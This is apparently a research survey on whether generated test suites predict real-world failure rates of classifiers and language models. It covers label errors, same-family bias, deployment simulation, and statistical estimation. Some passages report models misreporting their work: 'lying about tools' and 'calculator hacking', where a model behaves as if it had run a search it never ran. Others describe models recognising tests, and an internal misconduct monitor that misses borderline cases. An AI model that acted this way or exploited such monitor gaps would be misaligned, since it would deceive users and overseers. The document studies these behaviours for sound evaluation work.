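Suppose 50 of the 500 generated veiled threats are actually harmless, such as "See you at your daughter's game on Saturday". A perfect filter would flag the 450 real threats and let the 50 harmless messages through, and the testers would record 50 misses, an error rate of 10%. More generally, if w is the share of supposed threats that are harmless:

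measured miss rate = (1 − w) × true miss rate + w × (1 − false-alarm rate on the harmless messages)

Wrong labels have little effect on a very high miss rate, but they matter much more after a fix lowers it. Suppose 50 of the 500 messages labelled as threats are harmless. If the filter's 450 recorded misses include all 50, it missed 400 of the 450 real threats, or 89% instead of 90%. A fixed filter with 75 recorded misses (15%) may have missed only 25 real threats, or less than 6%. With only 20 recorded misses, it must have wrongly flagged at least 30 harmless messages. Developers who keep changing the filter until it has no recorded misses will have made it flag all 50.

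Most of the apparent failures that a search finds can be label errors. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates and mislabels 2% of them, and the classifier gets 1% wrong. The classifier will misclassify about 98 of the 9,800 correctly labelled candidates. It will also classify about 198 of the 200 mislabelled ones correctly, but these will count as failures because its answers disagree with the labels. About two-thirds of the apparent failures are label errors, and this share grows as the classifier improves.

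Wiles and colleagues estimated that Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the classifier's failure rate on any of their three plain prompts. Almost every wrong drawing would count as a classifier failure, so Imagen must have done better than average on those classes. Some of the recorded failures may still be Imagen's mistakes.

Searching for cases near the boundary of a class will also turn up cases on which reasonable people disagree, and their labels depend on how the testers combine votes. Gabriel and colleagues asked three workers about each message and counted it as toxic if at least one said so. If each worker has a 30% chance of calling a borderline message toxic, this rule labels it toxic 66% of the time, compared with 22% for a majority vote. Testers should report error rates both with and without disputed cases, so that readers can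 see how much the results depend on the voting rule.

Automatic labels need checking because their errors can bias the measured failure rate. Rashid and colleagues used a language model to rate the answers in their tests, and human reviewers found 60 errors in a random sample of 700 ratings. If all the errors were good answers rated as failures, a model that never failed would still have shown a failure rate of about 8.6%.

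### One model family in several roles

Having one language model both write and label the cases is cheap, but if the classifier comes from the same model family (models from one developer that share much of their design or training), the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the labelling model labels 100 of 500 veiled threats as harmless, and the classifier misses those 100 and 200 others. The testers will record 200 misses out of 400, or 50%, when the true miss rate is 60%.

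Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much seven language models benefited from taking tests they had written and labelled themselves. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on a human-made one, and 0.058 higher for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, an increase of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points. In separate experiments, the researchers attributed 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels that the model repeated when answering, and the rest to topic choice and writing style.

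If this is right, independent labels should remove most of the advantage. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models propose questions about whether a version of a software package meets a stated requirement. They discarded the models' answers and kept only questions on which two independently written programs agreed. No model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did significantly worse. With only 60 questions from each source, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. For example, GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher on its own family's questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

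Test texts written by a language model can favour that model even when an independent program does the scoring. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three language models write texts and then translate all of them into English. With independent scoring, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others', although the smallest difference could be chance. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* found a similar effect in search, where tests with generated queries often overrated systems based on language models, especially when a language model also judged the results.

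The translation study used languages that the models write poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which each model repeated its own stock phrases. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias, so testers can generate more cases than they need and discard the repetitive ones. In a separate chatbot test with English and Korean prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it.

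The average effect can be near zero even when the effects on individual models are large. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well language models use software tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks from their own family, but the differences for individual models ranged from about −19 to +28 points. GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, which put it clearly ahead of a model it would otherwise have tied with.

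A badly designed check may also miss family bias. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) subtracts the average accuracy of all other models from that of models in the family that generated the test, and interprets a difference near zero as a lack of bias. But the difference could also be near zero if a weaker family had an unfair advantage, so the check needs a comparison with a neutral test, like the one Yuan and colleagues used.

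The bias can also lower a family's score if testers keep only cases that its models fail. *M-GATE* (2026) built a grammar test from sentences that had fooled a panel of models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did better on sentences chosen without their own family's panel member, even when the researchers excluded that panel member from the comparison.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models favour their own family's answers when judging free text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge removed 61% of a same-family preference, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a small evaluation of a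 dental hygiene coach, found that no judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family.

Because family bias differs between models and tasks, we cannot assume that one standard correction will work for all of them. It is safer to have people, a program or an unrelated model check the labels, and to use several model families to write the cases. Reporting results separately for each family's cases will also show whether any model's score depends on cases from its own family.

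### Auditing a suite

An audit can start by checking the labels of about 200 randomly drawn generated cases. The testers mix these with natural messages, including harmless ones, so that reviewers can't assume every message is a threat. At least three people label each message separately, without seeing its source, its intended label or the classifier's answer. If the majority rejects the intended label for 20 of the 200 cases, the estimated share of wrong labels is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. Reviewing only the recorded misses would take less work, but it would leave harmless messages mislabelled as threats in the suite if the filter had flagged them, because the suite counts those flags as successes.

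Next, the testers check whether people or a simple model can tell generated cases from natural ones. They mix equal numbers of generated and natural veiled threats, so that the correct label gives no clue to the source. The simple model might use only word counts and punctuation, and the testers should score it on messages it hasn't trained on. Accuracy near 50% means it found no useful difference. If accuracy reaches 95%, the developers can use the features the model relies on to decide what to change. Some differences don't matter, so the testers should also compare the filter's miss rates on the generated cases that the model mistook for natural and on the other generated cases. A large gap suggests that the style of the generated cases is affecting the result. People should also sort the messages, since they may notice implausible content that can't be detected from word counts.

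Finally, the testers run the classifier on a few dozen natural instances of the failure mode. If the filter misses 24 of 40 natural veiled threats, its estimated miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 75%. This sample is large enough to show that the 90% miss rate measured on the suite is too high, but not to distinguish 60% from 70%. Wiles and colleagues made a similar check with 30 web photographs per search term. The classifier mistook none of the ordinary crayfish for a chain-link fence, but it mistook four of the crayfish in nets for one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine.

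Natural veiled threats are so rare that the testers may take their sample from users' complaints. Every threat in that sample would be one the filter had missed, because people can only complain about threats that reached them.

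## How well test scores have predicted failure rates in use

How closely test results must match failure rates in use depends on the decision. A company choosing among several filters only needs the test to rank them in the same order as their failure rates in use. A team deciding whether to release an update needs a lower error rate on the test to mean fewer failures after release. Anyone estimating how many threats will get through each day needs the error rate on the test to equal the failure rate in use, or a reliable way to convert one into the other.

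A test that gives the right rates also gives the right ranking and direction, but a suite that always showed 1.5 times the natural miss rate would rank every version of the filter correctly and get every rate wrong. A test that puts ten very different classifiers in nearly the right order may still get the direction of one update wrong, because it can swap two neighbours in the ranking, and successive versions of one classifier are often neighbours.

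### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of failure rates with the rates observed after several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their own forecasts came from deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations from an earlier one. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language-model grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassing someone or inventing the output of a tool. After each release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to users. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but did so after the release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

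The study measures a language model's misbehaviour rather than a classifier's errors, and all its authors work for the model's developer. The same automatic grader also produced both the predicted and the observed rates. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though both rates are half the true ones. The part of the study that applies to classifiers is its comparison of two ways of choosing test inputs.

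OpenAI usually tests on Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real conversations that has the same selection bias as any collection of saved failures. The simulation used a random sample of ordinary conversations instead.

The hard prompts covered nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, that gives 27 predictions of whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of these cases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

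Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the score did not change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and the hard prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right in 9 and the simulation in 8. The advantage of ordinary traffic is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest. But a suite that every model passes cannot detect a decline, and extremist replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1.

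In other cases, failure rates on hard prompts moved in the opposite direction from failure rates in use. Help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, but the failure rate on hard prompts about it rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Wrong labels can also make these rates misleading. OpenAI reported that the failure rate on hard prompts about hate rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. It investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

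### Turning a test score into a rate

GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in use, disallowed sexual replies were eight times as common as violent ones. The raw scores do not predict even which failures are most common in use, because they do not account for how often users raise each subject.

To convert the scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, using the results of three earlier models:

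log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

If α is 1, the two rates stay in proportion. If α is 0.5, a fourfold rise in the failure rate on the hard prompts goes with a doubling of the failure rate in use. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers first added 0.5 to each failure count and 1 to each total.

For harassment, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the hard prompts. Their failure rates in use were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000 replies. The best-fitting line has an α of about 0.43. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the prompts, for which the line predicts a rate of 47.6 per 100,000 replies, but its actual rate in use was 63.4.

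The table compares this and other forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the preceding model in the study.

| Misbehaviour | Outcome | Simulation | Converted from hard prompts | Preceding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
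| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | none | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

A line fitted to three points can give badly wrong predictions outside their range. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, and from this the line predicted a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the true rate.

The simulation came closer than the converted scores in six of the nine categories. Its median error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the converted scores. A significance test across the nine categories gave p = 0.047. But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmatory. The correction helped the hard prompts, and p was 0.006 before it.

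Fitting the line also requires natural failure rates for several earlier versions, so most people who have only a suite cannot make the conversion. In the invented example, the developers could not convert the filter's 90% into a rate in use without first measuring that rate for other versions of the filter.

### The forecast that nothing changes

A simpler forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. To compare forecasts, Williams and colleagues chose a scoring rule in advance. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N replies, the score is:

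−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation scored better than a forecast that assumed no change from the previous rate, but on average the two did about equally well (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong in categories chosen because they changed. Developers also cannot know before release which categories will change most. Still, the simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold increase in "lying about tools".

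The simulation's worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate about 21 times too low. To trace such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. Since the users and their messages were the same, any difference from GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

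A classifier such as a message filter should be easier to simulate because it needs no tools. Its developers can run a new version on stored messages and get the outputs it would have given in use. The remaining error comes from changes in what people write, and in this study it was moderate between releases a few months apart. Labeling is the harder problem, because someone has to find the threats among the messages that the filter did not flag.

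Over all 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Since the rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, this mostly shows that the simulation could separate common from rare misbehaviour. The median error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean an actual rate between about 7 and 15.

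Much more precise predictions may not be possible, because failure rates in use also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the weekly variation.

### Older public conversations

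Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a public substitute, WildChat, by offering people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. It contains 1 million conversations with models much older than the GPT-5 series.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Failure rates predicted from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less and were right 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing. OpenAI calls the dataset "a loose but useful proxy".

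These conversations were two to three years old, and the people who wrote them had volunteered to be recorded. Developers who have only old or partial natural data can therefore hope to estimate a classifier's failure rate to the right order of magnitude, though people who try to get past a filter may change their habits faster than ordinary chatbot users. WildChat's conversations were also with ChatGPT, so they may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'.

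### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

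A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one, so the researchers also looked for signs in the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of cases in real use and in 62% to 76% of cases in tests designed to provoke misconduct. In those tests, an automatic monitor also more often classified such reasoning as having influenced the model's decisions.

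The hard prompts came from real conversations, so models recognizing a test probably does not explain why these prompts predicted poorly. The more likely causes are how OpenAI selected them and, for extremism, that there were no failures to count. An ordinary classifier does not reason about its situation, but it can respond to the style of generated text. A language model used as a classifier could do both.

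### Generated and real images

Two studies of image classifiers directly compare generated test data with real data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in cross-sectional chest images. They tested the classifiers on 16,761 real images and the same number of generated ones, matched for patients' age and sex.

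The area under the ROC curve was almost the same on real images (0.9996) and generated ones (0.9985). This area is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. Two measures that use a threshold differed more. The F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 1.8 points lower on generated images. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, was 3.5 points lower.

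Recall, the share of diseased images that the classifier catches, fell from 99.35% to 98.47%, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 0.65% to 1.53%. Ibrahim and colleagues count recall among the stable measures because it fell by less than one point, but recall depends on the threshold.

Generated data also gave the wrong threshold. The best threshold was 0.24 for real validation images but 0.09 for the generated test images. Developers who set the message filter's threshold on generated threats could also get it wrong, and the filter would then have the wrong balance of misses and false alarms in use.

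The researchers also tested whether generated images could show which patients a classifier performs poorly on. They compared a large generated set and a small real set with a reference set of 71,037 real images. The generated set ranked seven patient groups in exactly the same order as the reference set. The small real set had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with the reference set on the Matthews coefficient.

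The rates agreed less well than the ranking did. The generated set gave better estimates of the coefficient than the small real set only for groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the latter. For those groups, the generated set's estimates were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. For larger groups, the generated set's average error was 0.178, compared with 0.070 for the small real set.

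Even this result may be too favourable, because the researchers trained the image generator on a collection that overlaps the yardstick. Only 24,969 images in the pool from which they drew the yardstick were new to the generator, so it must have trained on at least 65% of the yardstick's images. A developer with few real examples of some group could not train a generator this way. Another classifier's predictions also suggest that the generated patients were not always the requested age. Its predictions matched the requested age group for 37% of the images in the large generated set, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups.

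In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examined whether error rates on generated and real data have to agree. Suppose a generator never produces a certain kind of natural input. A sufficiently flexible classifier could then be right about everything the generator makes and wrong about every natural input of that kind. No amount of generated data would distinguish it from a good classifier, because the two differ only on inputs the test never contains.

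They built such a classifier to show that this can happen with realistic images. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of bears and big cats from written descriptions, then trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and real photographs with reversed labels. The network misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images, but 99.25% of the real ones.

A classifier's error on natural data can be bounded if it must give similar scores to similar inputs and the true labels also change gradually. Its error then exceeds the best possible classifier's by at most the probability that a natural input lies too far from every generated input the classifier handles correctly. This bound is hard to check in practice because it requires knowing how sharply the scores and true labels can change.

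Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a classifier like the one with reversed labels. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks of many designs on generated images alone and tested them on both generated and real images. For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated images tended to make more on real ones. For one generator, the error rate on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on real images.

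That is good evidence that error on generated data can rank networks by their error on real data, at least when the networks differ widely. It does not show that the two error rates were equal, and converting one into the other would again require real data to fit the line. The researchers call error on generated data an unreliable proxy for real performance. Their networks also never saw a real photograph of these animals in training, whereas most classifiers in use have learned from at least some natural data.

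### A monitor tested on real transcripts

OpenAI has published results on both benchmarks and real transcripts for a monitor that looks for misconduct by coding agents used inside the company. The monitor rates each transcript from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review those rated 3 or 4. It caught 100% of the misconduct in one benchmark and 99.1% in another. OpenAI then ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, and it rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. On 63 real transcripts that staff considered borderline cases of level 3, the figure was 69%.

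The benchmarks predicted the monitor's performance on clear cases quite well, although there were only 21 transcripts and all five misses in 210 runs could come from one of them. The benchmarks did not predict the monitor's 31% miss rate on borderline cases. If borderline cases outnumber clear ones by three to one in use, as they do among these transcripts, the monitor would catch about 76% overall.

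The monitor rated 98.2% of borderline cases at least 2, so most of its errors on them were small. But the review threshold is 3, so a small error can still mean that nobody reads the transcript. OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misconduct from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of level-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3.

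### Failures too rare for the sample

People who favour stress tests can accept all these findings and still argue that a sample of ordinary traffic is too small to show the rarest failures. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its deployment simulation. It says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to adversarial testing.

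Detecting an unfamiliar failure takes more examples than counting a known one. In their GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted a 95% chance of catching them all. With a sample of about 700,000 replies, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

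The hypothetical filter misses a veiled threat about once in 4,200 messages, which is often enough for a traffic sample to reveal the problem. A rarer failure, such as missing a threat written in a code that one gang uses, might not turn up for months. Testers who suspect it can write 20 such messages in an afternoon and check whether the filter catches them.

Ordinary traffic is better for finding common failures that nobody thought to test for. In a retrospective check, the automated search of simulated conversations found calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1 and that OpenAI was not tracking at the time.

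Constructed inputs can also help explain a failure. *Toward a public science of model behavior* recommends varying the conditions of a test widely to isolate what causes a behaviour. A tester could send the filter three versions of the same veiled threat, changing only whether it mentions a daughter, a workplace or a dog. Natural data rarely contains such a matched set.

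## Estimating how often failures occur in natural data

A failure-case suite can show that the filter misses veiled threats, but estimating how many it misses each day requires natural data. The amount of data required, and the number of messages people have to label, depend on what the testers already know.

### Known shares and error rates

The estimate is easiest when testers know what share of threats is veiled and how often the filter misses each kind of threat in natural data. They can then multiply each kind's miss rate by its share of threats and add the results, as in the calculation of the 7.2% overall miss rate. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate.

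The share matters as much as the error rate, and testers often know it less well.

| Veiled share of threats | Veiled threats missed per day | Overall miss rate | Overall miss rate using the suite's 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 240 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 8% | 480 | 9.4% | 11.8% |

If testers believe the share is 2% when it is really 4%, their count of missed veiled threats will be off by 120 a day. Using the suite's 90% with the correct share gives an error of the same size.

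If the testers can label only 500 natural threats, they must decide how many of each kind to label. For a stratified estimate:

squared standard error = the sum, over all kinds, of (share of that kind)² × (error within that kind) × (1 − error within that kind) / (number labelled of that kind)

For the overall miss rate, the best split is about 43 veiled threats and 457 plain ones, which gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. An even split raises it to 1.3 points. But the standard error of the miss rate on veiled threats alone is 7.5 points with 43 veiled threats, compared with 3.1 points with an even split. The right split therefore depends on which of the two rates the testers need.

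### Samples drawn at known rates

Testers can deliberately oversample difficult natural inputs and still recover the natural error rate, as long as they know how likely each input was to enter the sample. They weight each result by how much the sampling rule over- or under-represented that input, which is called importance weighting:

estimated error rate = (1 / n) × the sum, over the n sampled inputs, of (natural probability / sampling probability) × (1 if the classifier erred, 0 if it did not)

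To estimate the number of failures in stored messages, reviewers weight each failure they find by one divided by the message's chance of selection. Suppose that 500 of the day's 720 missed threats score just below the filter's threshold and the other 220 score much lower. Reviewers read one in 10 of the unflagged messages just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each missed threat they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

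The estimate is right on average but unreliable on any one day. On about four days in five, the reviewers find no threats in the second group, and their estimate is about 500. On most of the other days they find one, and the estimate is about 1,500. A few inputs with very large weights can dominate any importance-weighted estimate in this way. Sampling the second group more heavily makes the estimate more reliable but requires more labels.

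If the reviewers never read messages from the second group, the estimate will stay near 500 however many others they read. Importance weighting works only if every natural input the classifier gets wrong has some chance of being sampled. This requirement is called the overlap condition, and it may be impossible to tell from the sample alone that it has been violated.

Reichherzer and colleagues show how badly a violation can distort the result. They estimated how often a language model fine-tuned to write secure code still writes insecure code. Such failures were rare, so they reversed the effect of the fine-tuning until failures became common. They weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On tasks where the altered model produced at least 94% of the original's failures, the weighted estimates were between 0.80 and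 1.37 times the directly measured rates.

On one task where the altered model reproduced none of the original's failures, the weighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so the interval did not reveal the error. On another such task, the estimate was 11 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure how many failures the two models shared only because they had also sampled the original model directly, which took a great deal of computation.

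They at least knew the probability of every text under both models. Testers with a suite of veiled threats written by an employee or a chatbot would need to know how likely users were to send each exact message, which nobody can calculate. They would also need the probability that their own process produced each message, accounting for every change to the prompt and every discarded draft.

Testers can instead try to estimate the weights by training a model to distinguish natural veiled threats from generated ones, using equal numbers of each. If the model gives a generated message a probability c of being natural, that message's weight is c / (1 − c). But if the model separates the two sets almost perfectly, nearly all the weights will be close to zero, and the result will depend mostly on the few generated messages that look natural.

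Test prompts can overlap little with natural text. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may be closer than the queries to what attackers send.

### An automatic grader and a small labelled sample

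Testers often have plenty of natural data but few human labels. An automatic grader, such as a language model, can label everything cheaply, but its errors will bias the result. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the average error and subtract it:

corrected estimate = (grader's average on all inputs) − (grader's average on the labelled sample − human average on the labelled sample)

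Suppose the filter's false-alarm rate is 1%. It then flags 19,180 messages a day, of which 9,280 are threats and 9,900 are harmless. The testers want to estimate the harmless share. The grader labels 60% of all the flagged messages harmless. People label a random 500 of them and find 260 harmless (52%), while the grader labels 305 of the same 500 harmless (61%). The grader's figure is 9 points too high on this sample, so the testers subtract 9 points from 60% and get a corrected estimate of 51%, close to the true share of 51.6%.

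The human labels alone would have given 52%, so in this case the grader's main benefit is precision. If the grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 65 of the 500 messages, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. Without the grader, people would have had to label about 1,000 messages to get the same precision.

A poor grader can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, because subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. Some versions of the method therefore give the grader a weight between 0 and 1:

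corrected estimate = human average + weight × (grader's average on all inputs − grader's average on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader.

The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the same natural data, because a grader might classify nearly all generated threats correctly but misclassify many natural ones. A correction measured on the generated suite could then leave most of the bias in place. The grader that Williams and colleagues used for OpenAI's forecasts would need such a correction before anyone could treat its rates as the true rates.

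Prediction-powered inference helps less when failures are rare. Of the 980,820 messages that the filter does not flag each day, 720 are threats. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages contains 0.7 threats on average, so the correction depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include a threat that the grader missed.

### Generators fitted to natural data

Generated cases can help estimate a natural failure rate if the generator has learned from natural data. van Breugel and colleagues use this approach in a method called 3S Testing. They train a generator on the natural test set, use it to produce many cases from one small group, and measure the classifier's accuracy on these cases. The generator adds no new information about the world, but it can apply patterns from the whole test set to a group with few members. This may reduce random error by more than the error that the generator's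 mistakes introduce.

On groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 20.3 points with natural test cases alone to 11.9 points with generated ones. Adding the generated cases to the natural ones helped almost everywhere. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers train several generators from different random starts and report the average plus or minus two standard deviations. These intervals contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the test data. But generators trained on the same few cases can all make the same mistake, and the interval would not show it.

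3S Testing can also predict accuracy on a different population. The user changes the distribution of some features, such as age, and the generator generates the rest. This assumes that the other features and the correct labels still depend on the changed features in the same way. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on American cancer records and used a few facts about British patients to predict accuracy in Britain. Across seven classifiers, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 points when accuracy on the American test data was used as the prediction.

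That assumption may fail for a message filter. If veiled threats rose from 4% to 20% of all threats because users had learned to evade the filter, the new threats would probably be worded differently from the old ones. Van Breugel and colleagues also worked mainly with tabular data, where age and ethnicity have their own columns and a user can ask for a particular group. They warn that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real cases, which is when testers would most want it.

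Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived a lower limit on a classifier's natural error rate from generated cases and a small number of real ones. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions, each centred on one real labelled case. When there are many generated cases, the result is roughly:

true error ≥ (error on generated cases) − (disagreement within regions) − (allowance for chance)

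When a generated case is paired with a real case from the same region, disagreement is how often the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. It is large when the generated cases are much harder or easier than the real ones near them. The theorem assumes that the real cases are a random sample of natural data and that generated cases fall into the regions in natural proportions. Nobody knows those proportions, so the researchers took them from the generator.

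This limit would not help with the 40 natural veiled threats from the audit, of which the filter missed 24. A generated miss raises the total only in a region whose real threat the filter also missed, so the total is at most 60%, whichever generated cases are chosen. With 40 regions of equal weight, the allowance for chance at 95% confidence is 19 points. Subtracting it leaves a limit of at most about 41%, which is below the lower limit of 43% already obtained from the 40 natural threats alone.

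With 500 real cases, the allowance falls to between 5 and 6 points. In tests on three datasets with eight classifiers each, the limit was below the true error all 24 times, by at most 4.5 points. The unadjusted error on generated cases was much less accurate. On one banking dataset, it was 21.5% for a classifier whose true error was 10.2%, and 24.3% for another whose true error was 9.4%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Hoang Thanh and colleagues tuned the generator on the same large dataset from which they calculated the true error, which testers with only 500 labelled cases could not do. In their main experiments they also chose the 500 cases to be unrepresentative, with a fixed 3:2 ratio of the two classes, although the theorem assumes a random sample. A lower limit on the error can show that a classifier is too unreliable to release, but developers need an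 upper limit to show that it is reliable enough.

### Searching the messages that the filter did not flag

Moderators usually read only the messages that a filter has flagged. From these they can estimate its precision, the share of flagged messages that really are threats, but not how many threats it misses. Raising the threshold would usually increase precision, since the messages still flagged are the most obvious threats, and the moderators might think the filter had improved even though it missed more threats.

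The testers therefore have to search the unflagged messages too. Reading them at random is slow, because only 240 messages in a million are missed veiled threats. Suppose the testers build a simple detector for veiled threats, perhaps a list of phrases or a small language model, and run it on all of the day's messages, flagged and unflagged. It selects 5,000 of the 1,000,000. People label a random 1,000 of these and find 64 veiled threats, or 6.4%, which suggests about 320 among the 5,000. Allowing for chance, the number is probably between 250 and 400.

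The detector may also have overlooked some veiled threats. To check, people label a random 5,000 of the 995,000 messages it did not select and find none. At 95% confidence, the 995,000 messages could still contain up to 597 veiled threats. The day's total could be anywhere from about 320 to more than 900, so the detector may have found between about a third and all of them.

In the example, there are actually 400 veiled threats a day, so the detector missed 80. A random sample of 5,000 of the remaining messages would contain none of these 80 about two times in three. To lower the upper limit from 597 to 80, the testers would have to label about 37,000 messages without finding a veiled threat, which is very unlikely when 80 are present.

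The selected messages also give an estimate of the miss rate, but it may be too low, because a simple detector tends to find the more obvious cases and the filter probably catches more of those. Suppose the filter missed 34 of the 64 veiled threats that people found, or 53%. If it missed 170 of the 320 threats that the detector selected and 70 of the 80 that the detector overlooked, the true miss rate is 240 out of 400, or 60%.

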